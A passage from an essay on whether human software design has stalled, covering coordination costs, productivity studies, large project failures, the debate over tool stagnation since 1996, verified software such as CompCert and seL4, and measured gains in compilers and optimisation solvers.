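Adding people is the obvious way round the limit of one mind, but the people then have to coordinate. In a team of n, each member can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of communication channels is

n(n − 1) / 2

A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people, and a team of a hundred contains 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Suppose each pair needs half an hour a week to keep its work consistent. Each person then spends four and a half hours a week doing this in the team of ten, and 49.5 hours in the team of a hundred, which leaves no time to program.

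Coordination gets harder as a program ages. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of OS/360 at IBM with László Bélády, formulated laws of software evolution starting in the 1970s. According to the law of continuing change, a program that people use in the real world must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory. According to the law of increasing complexity, each round of changes makes the program more complex unless someone works to prevent it. For example, if a programmer adds a special case for one customer, then every later programmer has to allow for it.

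Under Lehman's law, a program that keeps changing becomes more complex unless people work to prevent it. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them tidying its program. If tidying grows in proportion to the program's size, it takes 40 hours after one doubling, 80 after two and 160 after three, which is more than the team has. The team can then hire more people, remove features or let the complexity grow. This growing workload suggests that progress on any one ageing program will slow, but someone can still start again with a simpler design.

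In *One Half a Manifesto*, a 2000 essay for Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that old code makes a fresh start difficult. His main complaint was that software is brittle: "Software breaks before it bends". One wrong character can stop a program, whereas a bridge with one faulty bolt will usually stand. Lanier held that brittleness leads to lock-in, where people keep old software because replacing it is too painful. The larger a program gets, the more old code dominates it, and the more time programmers spend on subtle incompatibilities between pieces written in different contexts. Deadlines make this worse, because preparing code for future programmers is slow and expensive.

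Lanier also described a "reverse Moore's Law", much like Wirth's law. A program on his old laptop had taken about an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, the same job ran overnight. Part of his explanation was that disk capacity had grown more than the speed of the connections that read the disks. If a disk holds 100 times as much and its connection is only ten times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, however good the program is. His example is therefore not a fixed-hardware comparison, because the disk, the connection and the number of files changed along with the software.

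Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved and that people had learned to run larger databases and networks. He also suspected that many of the failings he described would appear even if humans didn't write the code. If he was right, those failings come from deadlines and the way programs accumulate, and more capable designers would face them too.

### Building what nobody understands whole

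Programmers build systems too large for any one of them to understand. They do this by dividing a system so that each person needs to know only a small part of it in detail.

The most important technique is information hiding, which means hiding a component's internal workings so that other programmers can't come to depend on them. Suppose a company has 200 programs that work with dates, and each stores the year as two digits. When 2000 arrives, "00" looks earlier than "99", and programmers have to inspect all 200. If the programs had instead used a single date component for tasks such as counting the days between two dates, programmers could have changed how that component stored the year and left everything else alone. Brooks considered information hiding a real advance, though he classed the difficulty it removes as accidental.

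The same idea reduces the number of channels. If 100 people are divided into ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, each team has 45 internal channels and the leaders have another 45 among themselves. The total is 495, a tenth of the original 4,950. This works only if the teams' components are independent. If changes to one component keep affecting the other nine, the teams will have bugs and need unplanned meetings to coordinate.

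Reuse lets people use knowledge they don't have. A programmer who writes an online shop can call a component that encrypts card numbers without knowing the mathematics of encryption. The cryptographer who wrote that component need not know how a processor works, and the processor's designers need not know anything about shops. Dijkstra called the subroutine, a piece of code that any other part of a program can call, one of the greatest software inventions. He thought computing needed more such layers than any other technology, because a processor step took less than a millionth of a second and a program could run for hours, a ratio of more than ten billion. If each layer covers a tenfold range, the ratio spans about ten layers, and a programmer can work on one at a time.

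Even if no designer could build beyond their own ability alone, a group could build beyond the ability of any one member, because its members together know far more. They do not all have to be alive or employed at the same time, since a good component preserves its author's understanding for people who never meet the author. The remaining human limit is the ability to divide problems well, because somebody still has to see where the divisions should go.

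These methods have drawbacks. A simple description of a component sometimes leaves out details that matter. The encryption component may be correct but too slow for a busy shop, and the shop's programmer won't know why. Brooks objected more generally that simplified models work in physics because the details they ignore are not essential, whereas in software they often are. He also thought that dividing the design among many people harms it. The systems that attracted passionate fans, such as the operating system Unix and the language Pascal, were designed by one person or a few, while committees produced the language COBOL.

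Wirth's rule that people should build only systems that at least one person largely understands would avoid some of these problems, but it would also rule out many systems that people now use. Ignoring the rule has dangers too. *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* (Breck-McKye, 2026) quotes a former Microsoft engineer who says that the company rushed out Azure, its cloud-computing service, under competitive pressure and then covered its faults with automatic repair scripts, on-call staff and manual fixes. Breck-McKye, a software developer, takes this to describe a system of poor parts that nobody can understand as a whole. This is one critic's version of events, but the engineer blames haste and competition, the same institutional explanation that Wirth gave in 1995.

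### What the productivity figures measure

If complexity were overwhelming programmers, they would probably produce less per hour as systems grew. Three studies provide relevant data. Quantitative Software Management (QSM), which helps clients estimate the cost and length of software projects, covers 45 years in *Long Term Trends in Software Development*. Reifer (2017) compared two sets of industry benchmarks in *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century*. Edward Yourdon and Howard Rubin reported earlier figures in the late 1990s.

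| Study | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| QSM | Over 10,000 business projects completed since 1980, from a database of more than 14,400 | Productivity peaked in the 1990s, then fell, and has been flat since 2000 |
| Reifer | 1,000 projects from 93 US organisations in 2010, against benchmarks from 2000 | Productivity rose by 31.8% in commercial projects and 17.1% in defence projects |
| Yourdon and Rubin | Productivity over several years in the 1990s, and quality over the 12 years from 1985 | Productivity fell by 13% and quality rose by 75% |

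These results don't show a collapse, but they all fall far short of the gains Dijkstra hoped for. Reifer's commercial figure works out at about 2.8 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take 83 years. His defence figure is about 1.6 per cent a year.

QSM's sample covers more than 250 million hours of work on systems such as payroll, billing and inventory. The company's productivity index combines the amount of new and changed code with the time and effort a project took. QSM suspects that the 1990s peak is partly artificial, because many large projects of that decade fixed software that stored years as two digits and needed little original design. A typical project in the 1980s delivered over two and a half times as much new and changed code as one today for nearly twice the effort, which is at least a quarter more code per hour.

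This does not mean that programmers now achieve less, because QSM's measure of size leaves out code that a team reuses unchanged. A team that assembles most of a system from existing components therefore seems to have produced very little. The average project has also shrunk by about two thirds, which lowers the average score because larger projects tend to score higher on the index. Reliability has improved modestly. The median time between defects in a new system's first month rose from 3.5 days in the 1980s to 5.4 days in the most recent decade.

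Reifer counts reused code, but gives it less weight than new code. In his formula a new line counts as 1, a line in a component designed for reuse counts as 0.15, and an automatically generated line counts as 0.08. For a project with 10,000 new lines and 100,000 lines from components designed for reuse, Reifer would give a size of 10,000 + 15,000 = 25,000 lines, while QSM would give 10,000. If programmers relied more on reuse after 2000, as seems likely, Reifer's method would show a gain that QSM's would not. This could explain part of their disagreement, but nobody can check, because Reifer agreed with the 93 organisations to keep their project data confidential.

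His results have other weaknesses. Few projects appear in both the 2000 and the 2010 sets, so he is comparing largely different projects, and he had to adjust some of the older figures to make them comparable. He also explains that such figures are sensitive to definitions. Counting comments and blank lines can raise the apparent size of a program by 20 to 40 per cent. In one type of telecommunications project, releasing software with roughly three times as many defects can raise productivity by 18 to 40 per cent. Either change could produce an apparent gain as large as the one he found for commercial projects over a decade.

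Productivity and quality therefore need to be read together. Yourdon and Rubin's two figures may describe a single change, in which programmers spent more time preventing errors and less time writing code. Project size can also affect the result. The Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested Cleanroom, a method in which programmers check their code by careful reasoning and leave the testing to other people. In two early studies, the first with students writing small programs and the second with staff from an industrial laboratory, productivity rose by about 70 per cent. In a third study, on a large production project, the productivity gain vanished, although programmers still removed far more errors before testing. One would expect the gain to shrink in this way if coordination and complexity take up a larger share of the work on larger projects.

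Commercial interests are another reason for caution. QSM sells estimation services, and Reifer supplies productivity benchmarks to the organisations that give him data, so both benefit if managers believe such measurements are useful. But neither has an obvious reason to exaggerate a stall, and QSM gains little by reporting flat productivity to its clients.

A more serious problem is that all these measures miss technical sophistication. Lines of code measure size. Function points, the main alternative, measure what a program offers its users, such as inputs, reports and connections to other systems. Both are units of scope. Suppose a programmer spends a month replacing a 500-line route finder with a 200-line version that runs 100 times as fast. By these measures, the programmer produced only 200 lines and no new function points, so the month looks unproductive despite the large improvement.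 Flat productivity means that a unit of scope takes about as much work as it used to, which can be true whether sophistication has stalled or is advancing rapidly.

### Large projects that fail

Vinge thought a stall would show up as increasingly spectacular failures of software projects. Robert Charette, a contributing editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, has written about such failures since 2005 and reviewed the record there in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (November 2025). Pam (2025) reproduced his main figures. In constant 2025 dollars, worldwide spending on information technology has risen from $1.7 trillion in 2005 to $5.6 trillion, while success rates "have not markedly improved".

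Charette also estimated that failures of working systems cost the United States $1.81 trillion in 2022 and that failed development projects cost another $260 billion, in a passage quoted in *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects* (Nielsen, 2025). The US defence budget that year was $778 billion. The industry body CISQ had already estimated $260 billion for failed projects in 2020, according to Slashdot's *Estimated Cost of Poor Software Quality in the U.S. in 2020*, so the 2022 figure may repeat the older estimate. The much larger cost of failures in working systems depends partly on how many businesses rely on each system.

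The rate of failure is uncertain because people define failure differently. Charette estimated in *Why Software Fails* (IEEE Spectrum, 2005) that organisations abandon 5 to 15 per cent of projects before or shortly after delivery. Counts that include late and over-budget projects are far higher. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites an article whose title gives two possible rates, 70 per cent or 10 to 15 per cent. In *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates* (2026), Arcidiacono compared figures from 2017 with recent reports by three organisations that track projects and found rates largely unchanged.

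IEEE Spectrum's 2015 review of ten years of IT failures was inconsistent about whether they have become more frequent. In one passage, which appears in MetaFilter's *Lessons From a Decade of IT Failures*, the magazine says this is impossible to tell, though the failures' combined consequences seem worse. In another, which High Scalability's *Five Lessons from Ten Years of IT Failures* quotes, it says failures are happening more regularly. Nobody has a complete list of failures, and a magazine that collects them will find more as the number of projects grows.

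Vinge imagined a disaster caused by a new air traffic control system. In a comparable real case, the US Federal Aviation Administration cancelled its new system, and passengers suffered delays because the old one stayed in use. The agency had begun planning the replacement in 1981, and by the time it gave up in 1994, it had spent more than $2.6 billion and the predicted cost had tripled, according to IEEE Spectrum. As of May 2005, according to the National Academies, 11 of the agency's 16 major acquisitions were over budget, by more than $5.6 billion in total, and nine were between two and twelve years late, with software as the main reason.

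Larger programs do seem more likely to fail. Charette told The World (2015) that this is true of government programs, though he mentioned an exception, a Pentagon logistics system that came in early and under budget. IRPP's *Ending the IT Megaproject Curse* (2026), by Sean Boots, finds that very large Canadian federal projects "routinely fail". Boots recommends capping spending and dividing large projects into smaller ones. If limited understanding causes the failures, this is sensible because each group would have less to understand. But Boots also blames incentives that favour very large projects and leave the government dependent on a few established suppliers.

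Charette's list of causes is similarly mixed, with unrealistic goals and unmanaged risks alongside an inability to handle a project's complexity. In the passage Pam reproduces, he argues that the overwhelming majority of failures involve avoidable causes that investigators have documented for decades. If he is right, most failed projects fall short of what their designers could have achieved, so they provide little evidence of where the limit of human design ability lies.

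An unchanged failure rate can also hide progress if projects get larger. Suppose an organisation fails on 10 per cent of its small projects and 40 per cent of its large ones, and a fifth of its projects are large. Its overall failure rate is 16 per cent. Later it fails on only 5 per cent of small projects and 27 per cent of large ones, but half of its projects are now large, so the overall rate is still 16 per cent. It is unclear whether this has happened across the industry. QSM's business projects have become smaller, but QSM counts each release separately, and many small releases can add up to a large system.

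The rest of Vinge's scenario, in which disappointed customers stop buying new hardware, has not happened. By Charette's figures, over two decades of failures, customers increased their spending by about 6 per cent a year after inflation.

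## Did languages, operating systems and compilers stop advancing in the 1990s?

Programmers' tools are better evidence of technical sophistication than productivity figures or failed projects, because a new language or operating system can change what people are able to build. Jonathan Edwards, a former research fellow at MIT, argued on his blog, Alarming Development, in January 2021 that progress in these tools had largely stalled around 1996. His post drew dozens of replies, many from programmers who had worked through the period he described.

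### Edwards's two lists

Edwards compared the technologies that existed by 1996 with those that followed. His first list has 23 entries, including the languages LISP, C, Python and Java, the operating systems Unix and Windows, the database language SQL and the World Wide Web. The second has 16, including the language Rust, Amazon's cloud services, the website framework Rails, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. He considered the later technologies useful but incremental. Rails made web programmers much more productive by combining existing technologies neatly, and V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, extended techniques from Smalltalk and Java.

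Both lists average about 0.6 entries a year, so their lengths don't show a slowdown. The first covers nearly forty years, starting with LISP in 1958, and the second covers 25. Edwards's case depends on his judgement that the later entries are less original.

One reader asked whether he wanted important new ideas or software that uses old ideas to do something new for many people. Edwards answered that he wanted "new ideas that improve practice". An idea can take years to pass this test, as his own example of Rust shows. In a language such as C, a program can release a block of memory and then mistakenly use it again, when it may already hold other data. With ownership types, each block has one owner, and the compiler rejects any program that could use a block after its owner has given it up. Edwards dated ownership types to 1998, but Rust, which made them popular, had its first stable release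 in 2015. Anyone applying his test in 2014 would have missed them. By 2021, ideas from before 1996 had had at least 25 years to prove useful, while an idea from 2010 had had only 11. Delay can't explain everything, though, since the Web went from a physics laboratory to millions of users in about five years.

Edwards left out machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. He agreed that it had made real progress, but he was writing about programming by people and thought machine learning was arguably a different kind of software. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about human design, though it removes the most obvious counterexample. In the discussion under Slashdot's *Are We Experiencing a Great Software Stagnation?* (2021), one reader challenged a sceptic of machine learning to spend no more than an hour writing a program that could tell a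 photograph of a dog from one of a cat.

### Money, nerve and other explanations

Edwards blamed the internet boom. For the first time programmers could get rich quickly, so ambitious people went to Silicon Valley and founded companies. Developing new technology is slow and risky, and investors do better by paying excellent programmers to struggle with existing tools and then selling the company. Only the largest firms have the money and time to create new technology, but Edwards thought they preferred to solve their own problems with as little disruption as possible. He thought universities were no better, because risky long-term research is a poor way to get tenure.

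He also considered whether people had already invented everything, so that a 50-year-old operating system and 25-year-old languages were as good as software would get. He rejected this idea, arguing that no technology has ever been permanent, and concluded that programmers had "lost the will to improve". The history of other technologies only weakly supports his argument, because some of them do mature. One commenter compared the Boeing 747 with the 787, which is some fifty years newer, lighter and more fuel-efficient, but not revolutionary. The commenter thought the easy discoveries in software were over too, which would mean slower progress.

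A few commenters blamed the limits of the human brain. One cited the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on how few items people can hold in mind at once, and argued that any program longer than ten lines exceeds that limit. But the designers of Unix and Smalltalk had the same limit, so it cannot by itself explain why progress stopped in 1996. Something else must have changed, such as the size of the systems newcomers have to work with.

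On 5 January, a few days after the original post, Edwards acknowledged substantial progress in making websites work for enormous numbers of users, which large companies needed. But he thought tools for small businesses and individuals had languished or got worse. His examples were Visual Basic for small business applications and HyperCard for personal ones. If he is right, designers kept improving the software that rich customers wanted, which is hard to explain by a general limit on their ability.

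### Pike's unchanged workstation

Rob Pike had made a similar complaint 21 years earlier at Bell Labs, the research laboratory where Unix began. Pike (2000), in *Systems Software Research is Irrelevant*, charted the number of new operating systems presented at SOSP, a leading conference on the subject, and used the chart to argue that the field was in decline. He also compared a high-end workstation of 1990 with one of 2000:

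| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 33 MHz | 600 MHz |
| Memory | 32 megabytes | 512 megabytes |
| Network | 10 megabits a second | 100 megabits a second |
| Software | Unix, X Windows, Emacs, TCP/IP | The same, plus the Netscape browser |
| Languages | C, C++ | The same, plus Java and a little Perl |

The processor's clock ran 18 times as fast and the memory was 16 times as large, but the software was nearly the same. *Utah2014* (2014) extends the table by 14 years and finds that the newer column supports Pike's argument even more strongly.

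Of the many causes Pike listed, the need to follow existing standards matters most for lock-in. A new system must follow many of them to exchange files, messages and web pages with existing systems. Pike estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of the work on Plan 9, his own operating system, went directly or indirectly into honouring standards that other people had set. At that rate, ten people who spent five years on a new system would have only two and a half to five of their 50 person-years for their own ideas.

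Pike mainly attributed the fall in the number of new operating systems to the scale of the work. A realistic system took many person-years and up to five years from design to final version. This was too much for most university departments, so researchers measured or adjusted existing systems instead. This is a human limit, but it concerns how many people a project can pay and for how long. Pike did not think ideas had run out, and he proposed several things to build, including a new kind of graphical interface.

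The table exaggerates the stall because it lists only names. "Unix" appears in both columns no matter how much of it programmers rewrote. A commenter on Edwards's post had studied the source code of Linux, the free version of Unix, and thought it far more complex than anything before it. Pike called his talk a polemic that might be darker than reality, and said that most of the innovation in the 1990s came from Microsoft. He later helped design Go, which Edwards listed as an incremental improvement.

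### Gradual types, solvers and distributed systems

The most technical objection to Edwards came from a commenter he addressed as Sam, who listed research areas that had developed since 1996. One is gradual typing. A type is a label such as "number" or "text" that lets a compiler catch mistakes like multiplying a name by three. Most older languages either required types everywhere or did without them, while a gradually typed language lets programmers add them to one part of a program at a time. Another area is solver-aided programming, in which the programmer states what a piece of code should do, and an automatic solver looks for an input that makes it fail or for code that meets the description.

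Edwards conceded that Racket, a language descended from LISP, had kept developing through solid research. He dismissed most of the other examples as usable only by people with doctorates or as recycled old ideas. He saw TypeScript, which adds optional types to JavaScript, as a sign of how far people will go to live with a flawed language. But that is an objection to JavaScript, and TypeScript appears to pass his test because it brought a fairly new idea to a very large number of working programmers.

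Sam also argued that much of the intellectual effort in computing had moved from single-user machines to distributed systems, which spread one job over many computers. Large distributed systems have to cope with frequent breakdowns. If each computer breaks down once in three years on average, a cluster of a thousand has about one breakdown a day, and a program that needs all of them will rarely finish a job that takes a week. Another commenter said that the cloud is still the same computer in a data centre, but software that keeps working through breakdowns can finish jobs that older software could not finish on the same machines.

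Fioretti (2021), in *WHAT stopped in 1996?*, agreed with Edwards about the influence of money but defended incremental work, which may meet more real needs than many investor-funded projects. He complained that repackaging had made web browsers extremely complex and websites fragile. He and Edwards disagree largely about what counts as progress, so it helps to look at programs whose abilities are easier to establish.

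### A compiler and a kernel with proofs

Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program is free of certain errors, which testing cannot do. Researchers had worked on them since the 1960s with limited success. In *Computer Systems Research*, a lecture at Oxford, Butler Lampson listed them among the promising ideas that had not worked out. In *Gold and Fool's Gold* (August 2006), Lampson moved them to a list of ideas whose success was still in doubt. Within three years, two groups had published proofs for software that people could use.

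Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, at the French research institute Inria. A bug in an ordinary compiler can turn a correct program into faulty machine code. Leroy's group proved that when the main stages of CompCert translate a program with a well-defined meaning, the result behaves as the source program requires. They used the proof assistant Coq to check each logical step. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of definitions and proofs.

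CompCert also produced reasonably fast code. In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), its code ran more than twice as fast as the unoptimised output of GCC, a standard free compiler, and 12 per cent slower than GCC's code at the second optimisation level. The test suite was too small for firm conclusions. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested compilers independently with randomly generated programs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), and found more than 325 unknown bugs in various compilers. In six years of processor time, they found no case in which the verified stages of CompCert generated wrong code.

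The second program, seL4, is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls memory and which programs may communicate. A bug there can expose everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a mathematical specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine code were correct. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse.

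Neither program has become a standard tool. Most C programmers still use GCC or its rival LLVM, and ordinary phones, laptops and servers run kernels without proofs like seL4's. But the company AbsInt sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU has used it for the controls of emergency generators in nuclear power plants. Engineers ran seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter in a US military research programme, and developers have since used it in other systems where security matters.

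One reason is the effort required. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for a ten-million-line system would take more than 12,000 person-years, over twice the effort IBM put into OS/360. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that effort grows only in proportion to length.

These two systems are an advance in technical sophistication because no earlier compiler or general-purpose kernel offered the same guarantees, although Edwards could fairly reply that program proofs are an old idea and that these two have changed practice only in a few niches. Faster hardware doesn't explain the advance. A kernel of 8,700 lines would have fit easily on a 1996 computer. CompCert took 4.6 seconds to translate a 3,000-line program, so it would have needed about four minutes on a machine 50 times slower. Faster computers did help with checking the proofs, but people had to devise the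 arguments.

### How fast do compilers improve?

Researchers can measure progress in compilers more precisely, because they can compile the same program with an old and a new compiler and time both versions on one machine. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a pessimistic counterpart to Moore's law: advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 per cent a year.

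Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, explained how Proebsting arrived at the figure. Proebsting assumed that compiler optimisations make a program run about four times as fast, and that people had been working on them for 36 years. A fourfold speedup is two doublings, or one every 18 years. He had picked both numbers so that the result would resemble Moore's law.

Scott measured the ratio on a 600 MHz workstation with two standard sets of programs. For everyday programs that work mainly with whole numbers, optimisation gave an average speedup of 3.3, or one doubling every 26 years over the 45 years since 1955. For scientific programs the average was 8.1, or one doubling about every 15 years (Scott gives 16). Two programs with speedups of about 17 raised that average considerably, and the median of the nine was 5.9. Scott took the optimised timings from the manufacturer and compiled the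 unoptimised scientific programs with a different compiler, so part of the ratio may reflect the choice of compiler.

The method has a more basic flaw, which is that it uses a modern compiler with its optimisations switched off to stand in for a compiler from 1955. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) calls comparing optimised with unoptimised code an obvious but wrong way to test the law. da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025), in *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, measured the same kind of ratio on 28 programs from a 2017 test suite and got 2.44. This is lower than in Scott's test, probably because the programs and processors differ rather than because compilers have become worse. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) notes that hardware designers sometimes adopt compiler techniques, which leaves the compiler less to do.

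Direct comparisons of old and new compilers are scarce, and their results vary:

- *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compares LLVM versions from 2010 and 2020 on a graphics library. The newer version's code was typically 10 to 20 per cent faster, where the law predicts about 50 per cent, and compiling took more than twice as long. At 15 per cent a decade, speed would double only about every 50 years. The library's author had already tuned the code by hand, however, so the compiler had less left to improve.
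- da Silva and colleagues compared versions of GCC nine years apart on one artificial program. Running time fell by 27 per cent at the highest standard optimisation level, which makes the code 1.37 times as fast and implies a doubling in about 20 years. Compiling took 42 per cent longer.

Both results are gains on fixed hardware well after 1996, so compilers have not stalled. But the gains are small, and two comparisons on different programs are not enough to show whether progress is slowing.

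There is good evidence that compilers could produce faster code. *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) reports a 27 per cent improvement in running time from trying at least 100 combinations of settings on GCC 4.1.1, a version that was then eight years old. Da Silva and colleagues found the same percentage improvement after nine years of development on their own program. The order in which a compiler applies its optimisations also matters, because one can destroy an opportunity for another. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) describes a system that can reverse optimisations and try others. On selected files, its code ran over 20 per cent faster than LLVM's and over 30 per cent faster than GCC's, but took much longer to produce.

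*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* gives a plausible reason why this speed goes unused. Finding the best machine code involves search problems that no known method can solve efficiently, and programmers expect compilation to take seconds. Compiler maintainers also have to fix bugs, support new processors and respond to security flaws. The mathematics is hard, but the compilers in use are limited first by how much time people will spend on optimization.

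### Speed that programmers leave unused

Programmers often leave far more speed unused than compilers do. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that software, algorithms and hardware architecture would have to provide further gains as transistors approach their minimum size. Their main example multiplies two matrices, which are tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The running time falls from about seven hours to 0.41 seconds on the same computer, which is more than 60,000 times faster.

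Each number in the result comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The program multiplies 4,096 pairs of numbers and adds the products, and it does this for every position in the result. In total this takes 2 × 4,096³ steps of arithmetic, or about 137 billion. Tao Schardl, one of the paper's authors, has published a fuller sequence of versions from an MIT course, with slightly different timings. Schardl (2023) starts with a simple program in Python:

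| Version | Running time in seconds | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 9 |
| C | 1,155.77 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 177.68 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisations switched on | 54.63 | 385 |
| Work shared among processor cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Matrices divided into smaller blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 30,272 |
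| Programmer chooses vector instructions | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Every version does essentially the same arithmetic. Python is slow partly because it interprets each instruction while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the instructions beforehand. Changing the order of the loops helps because a processor typically fetches eight neighbouring numbers from memory at once. If the matrix is stored row by row, a program that reads along a row uses all eight, while one that reads down a column uses only one. Smaller blocks help because a block can stay in the processor's fast memory until the program has finished with it. Vector instructions apply the same operation to several numbers at once.

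The final version still reaches only about 42 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak. It is nearly 3,000 times as fast as the plain C program, a gain of about eleven and a half doublings. Compilers improving at Proebsting's rate would need around two centuries to match that gain. Using all the processor's cores, which the plain program did not do, accounts for a factor of about 18.

The example shows how much a skilled person can gain with known methods, but matrix multiplication is an unusually favourable case. Its steps are regular and mostly independent, whereas a payroll program follows many different rules and spends much of its time waiting for data. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* warns that such gains will be uneven, sporadic and subject to diminishing returns. Not every programmer has to repeat the work, because a single line of Python can call a professional library. In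 FastCode's figures, one such library from Intel does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds.

It can also make sense not to optimize a program. Multiplying two matrices with 100 rows and columns takes about two million steps, which the slow Python program would finish in roughly a third of a second. Paying an expert to speed that up wouldn't be worthwhile. But when millions of people use a slow program, each of them loses a little time and electricity. The company that wrote it bears none of these losses, so it has little incentive to make the program faster, which is the reason behind Wirth's law.

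### Costs and lock-in

This record does not fit well with a hard ceiling on software progress. Designers produced software with new guarantees after 1996, compilers kept improving on fixed hardware, and experiments found further speedups that the standard compilers did not achieve. Compiler optimisation seems to have progressed slowly, but with so few measurements it is hard to tell whether returns are diminishing.

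For languages and operating systems, an institutional stall is the better explanation, though only for some kinds of tool. That explanation requires a clearly better alternative that the industry passed over. CompCert and seL4 are imperfect examples because CompCert's code is slower than its rivals' and proofs for large systems would be extremely expensive, so many firms have good reason to ignore them. A commenter under Edwards's post described a case closer to lock-in. He had spent 15 years designing a language called Pliant and built a nearly complete operating system with it in about 200,000 lines, by his count a hundredth of the size of a standard Linux system. He said it had no success at all and blamed his lack of marketing. As with Oberon, the designer is judging his own work, and his system may be smaller because it does less.

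Lock-in also explains why the same names keep appearing in Pike's table. A new operating system is of little use without programs, and programmers write for systems that already have users. Designers can get around this problem by imitating Unix, but then their system is another Unix. Greater ability would help them only a little, because a team twice as talented as Pike's would still have had to support the same standards before anyone could use its system.

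## Have algorithms kept improving when the hardware is held fixed?

Few people have timed old compilers against new ones, but many have done this for optimisation solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of restrictions. A solver might work out the cheapest way to supply 500 shops from 20 warehouses. Vendors sell these programs and regularly release new versions, so researchers can run an old and a new version on the same problem and computer.

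### How a solver works

In a linear program, the plan is a list of numbers, and the goal and restrictions are sums of those numbers, each multiplied by a constant. In a mixed-integer program, some of the numbers must also be whole. Suppose a firm has $3 million to spend on two possible depots, each of which costs $2 million and would earn $1 million a year. If it builds amounts x and y of the two depots, it wants to maximize x + y while keeping 2x + 2y ≤ 3. If it could build fractions of a depot, it would build one and a half and earn $1.5 million a year. But x and y must each be 0 or 1, so the best it can do is build one depot and earn $1 million a year.

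Requiring whole numbers makes a problem much harder, because 50 yes-or-no choices allow 2⁵⁰ plans, about a quadrillion. Solvers avoid checking them all by using a method called branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the easier linear program, whose answer is at least as good as any plan that follows the rule. If the answer includes half a depot, the solver splits the problem into one version with that depot and one without it, and solves each as a linear program. It drops a version if the earnings in that linear program's answer are no higher than those of a whole-number plan it has already found. Each version is called a node, and the running time depends largely on the number of nodes.

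Cutting planes are extra restrictions that reduce this number. In the example, dividing the budget restriction by two gives x + y ≤ 1.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, the solver can add the restriction x + y ≤ 1. This rules out one and a half depots without ruling out any real plan, and the solver no longer needs to branch. Presolving simplifies the problem before the search begins. For example, if the list included a third depot costing $5 million, the solver could delete it immediately.

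### How much faster solvers have become

Robert Bixby, the chief executive of the solver company Gurobi, measured successive versions of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on 1,892 mixed-integer problems from industry and universities. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, plotted his results by release date and found that the solvers' speed on fixed hardware had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. This made them roughly 700,000 times faster, compared with a gain of about 1,500 times from Moore's law over the same period.

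Other long-run estimates are similar. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (Mazumder and Radchenko, 2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015, and a separate gain of about 570,000-fold from hardware between 1993 and 2015. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby in which solvers from 2019 are 3.5 million times as fast as those from 1990, not counting hardware gains.

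Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) reported much smaller numbers in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They estimated that over about 20 years, better software made solvers 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs and nine times as fast on linear programs, while hardware became 20 times as fast. To isolate the hardware's contribution, they timed a part of CPLEX whose code had apparently not changed. In slides about the study, they report that this code took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern processor. The 2019 version of CPLEX also took 56 seconds on the modern processor, so the twentyfold gain came from the hardware.

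| Source for mixed-integer programs | Period | Gain from software | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 21 years | About 700,000 | 13 months |
| Mazumder and Radchenko | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 15 months |
| *The Mathematics of László Lovász* | 1990–2019 | 3.5 million | 16 months |
| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 3.5 years |

### A slowdown or a different measure?

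Much of the apparent sharp slowdown after 2001 in the table comes from how the gains were measured. The factor of 50 covers only the 105 problems, out of 339, that both the old and the new solvers could finish within a day, which leaves out the largest improvements. In the newest collection of 240 problems, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

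To include such problems, researchers have to decide how much time to count for each run the old solver didn't finish. Koch and colleagues tried several rules on the 2017 collection, using the same solvers and problems each time. With a limit of one hour, and an hour counted for each unfinished run, the gain was 37. With a 24-hour limit it was 335. It was 1,647 when they counted ten times the 24-hour limit for each unfinished run, and 8,125 when they counted a hundred times the limit.

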